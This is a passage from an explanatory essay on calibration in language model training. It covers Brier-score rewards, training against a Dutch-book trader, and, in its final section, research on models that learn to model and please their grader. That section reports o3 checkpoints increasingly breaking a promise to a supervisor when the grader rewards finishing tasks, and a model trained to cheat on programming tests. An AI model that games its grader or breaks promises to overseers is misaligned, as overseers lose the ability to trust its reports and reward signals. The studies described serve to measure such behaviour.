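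Much of the information about which answers were right was available without the Brier reward. When a model was rewarded only for correctness, its stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the average probability it gave to the words of its answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the Brier-trained model's stated confidence. The Brier reward therefore mainly changed the number the model stated. This looks more like elicitation than the weather example does, although a number that predicts correctness need not be a belief.

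Simply telling the other model to analyse its uncertainty did little, reducing its gap from 0.37 to 0.34.

The Brier reward also made the model's confidence levels more coherent, even though it scored each one separately. Like Matta and colleagues, Damani and colleagues added up the model's confidence in its different answers to each question. The totals, which should not exceed 1, were close to 1 on questions like those used in training. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, so the model could still be confident of several incompatible answers.

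### Training against a Dutch book

Dragonevskiy proposes penalising incoherence directly. During training, a trader looks for bets that would make a sure profit at the model's stated probabilities, and that profit becomes part of the loss:

task loss + λ × trader's profit + μ × Brier penalty on claims whose truth is known.

The numbers λ and μ set the weight of each part. The trader may combine only a few related claims at a time, because checking a large set of probabilities for complete coherence can take an impractical amount of computation. Dragonevskiy defines a model's understanding by how little this limited trader can win. This use of "understanding" is contentious, but the training method doesn't depend on it.

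In the main experiments, the trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. If a model gives a claim 0.7 in one format and 0.5 in the other, the trader's profit is half the difference, or 0.1. The model was a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests used claims it had not seen in training:

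| Training | Median profit from negations | Average profit from formats |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Task loss only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task loss and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| All three parts | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone reduced contradictions between claims and their negations, but not between formats. Adding the trader reduced both kinds without making the model less accurate. It classified 84.8 per cent of new facts correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent after training on the task loss alone.

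In two of four runs of an earlier version without a Brier penalty, the trader's profit almost vanished, but the models' probabilities stopped tracking the truth. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this failure. In one, every probability was about 0.5. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the facts. Even with all three parts, one of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model fell to 51.3 per cent on the facts. Four more runs with different weights avoided this.

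These failures illustrate the main objection to training for coherence, which is that a model can become coherent by changing its true answers to fit its false ones. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a true claim and 0.7 to that claim's negation. Any pair of answers that adds up to 1 leaves the trader without a profit:

| Claim and negation | Trader's profit | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
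| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.98 |

By the dominance theorem, moving to the nearest coherent answers, here 0.6 and 0.4, lowers the total Brier penalty, even though it makes the answer to the true claim worse. Training may instead end at a different coherent pair, such as 0.3 and 0.7, if the parameters make the first answer easier to change than the second.

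Dragonevskiy also mathematically adjusted an untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. This raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs of differently worded claims.

Only the task loss and the Brier penalty connect the model's answers to the facts, and both need claims whose truth somebody already knows.

### When the network models its grader

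None of this requires a network to represent the process that trains it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a network doesn't come to pursue reward just because reward shaped it. But a network might still come to pursue reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out that very different motivations can lead to behaviour that earns a high reward. For example, one forecasting network might estimate whether it will rain, while another estimates what the grader will record. As long as the grader's records are accurate, both give the same forecasts and get the same reward.

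In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell such motivations apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For the first copy, the documents said that the grader preferred code in style A and the users preferred style B. For the second copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used style A than the second did.

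The reversal is essential. Without it, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style because it inferred that users would like it too. Højmark and colleagues kept the claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

The method was applied to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly later in the run, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less over the run when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so a general improvement in learning from documents would not explain the trend.

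In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then complete a task that required it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
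| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 points for this model and 33 for the original. The check worked less well on a model they had trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, which may explain the result. The o3 trend also comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, so it doesn't show how strongly other models respond to beliefs about their graders.

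For a model that aims at a good grade, a proper score works as an incentive again, but the forecast that minimises the expected penalty is the probability that the grader will record the event. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in rain and thinks the grader misses 10 per cent of wet days and records 30 per cent of dry days as wet. Its best report is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The honest report of 0.6 would have a higher expected penalty than 0.66. The two numbers would be equal if the model's estimated error rates for the grader were zero, or if those rates implied that the two kinds of mistake cancel out on average. A scorer who knew those rates could calculate 0.6 from 0.66.

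A network without any information about a grader would also end up at 0.66 if it learned from records with these errors, because the loss drives its output towards the frequency in the records. If the records became accurate, a network that had only learned the frequency would keep giving 0.66 until further training altered it, while one that predicted its grade would change its forecast as soon as it learned of the change. Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, but their design would also work for forecasts. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents describing opposite errors by the grader and then ask both for the probability of rain.
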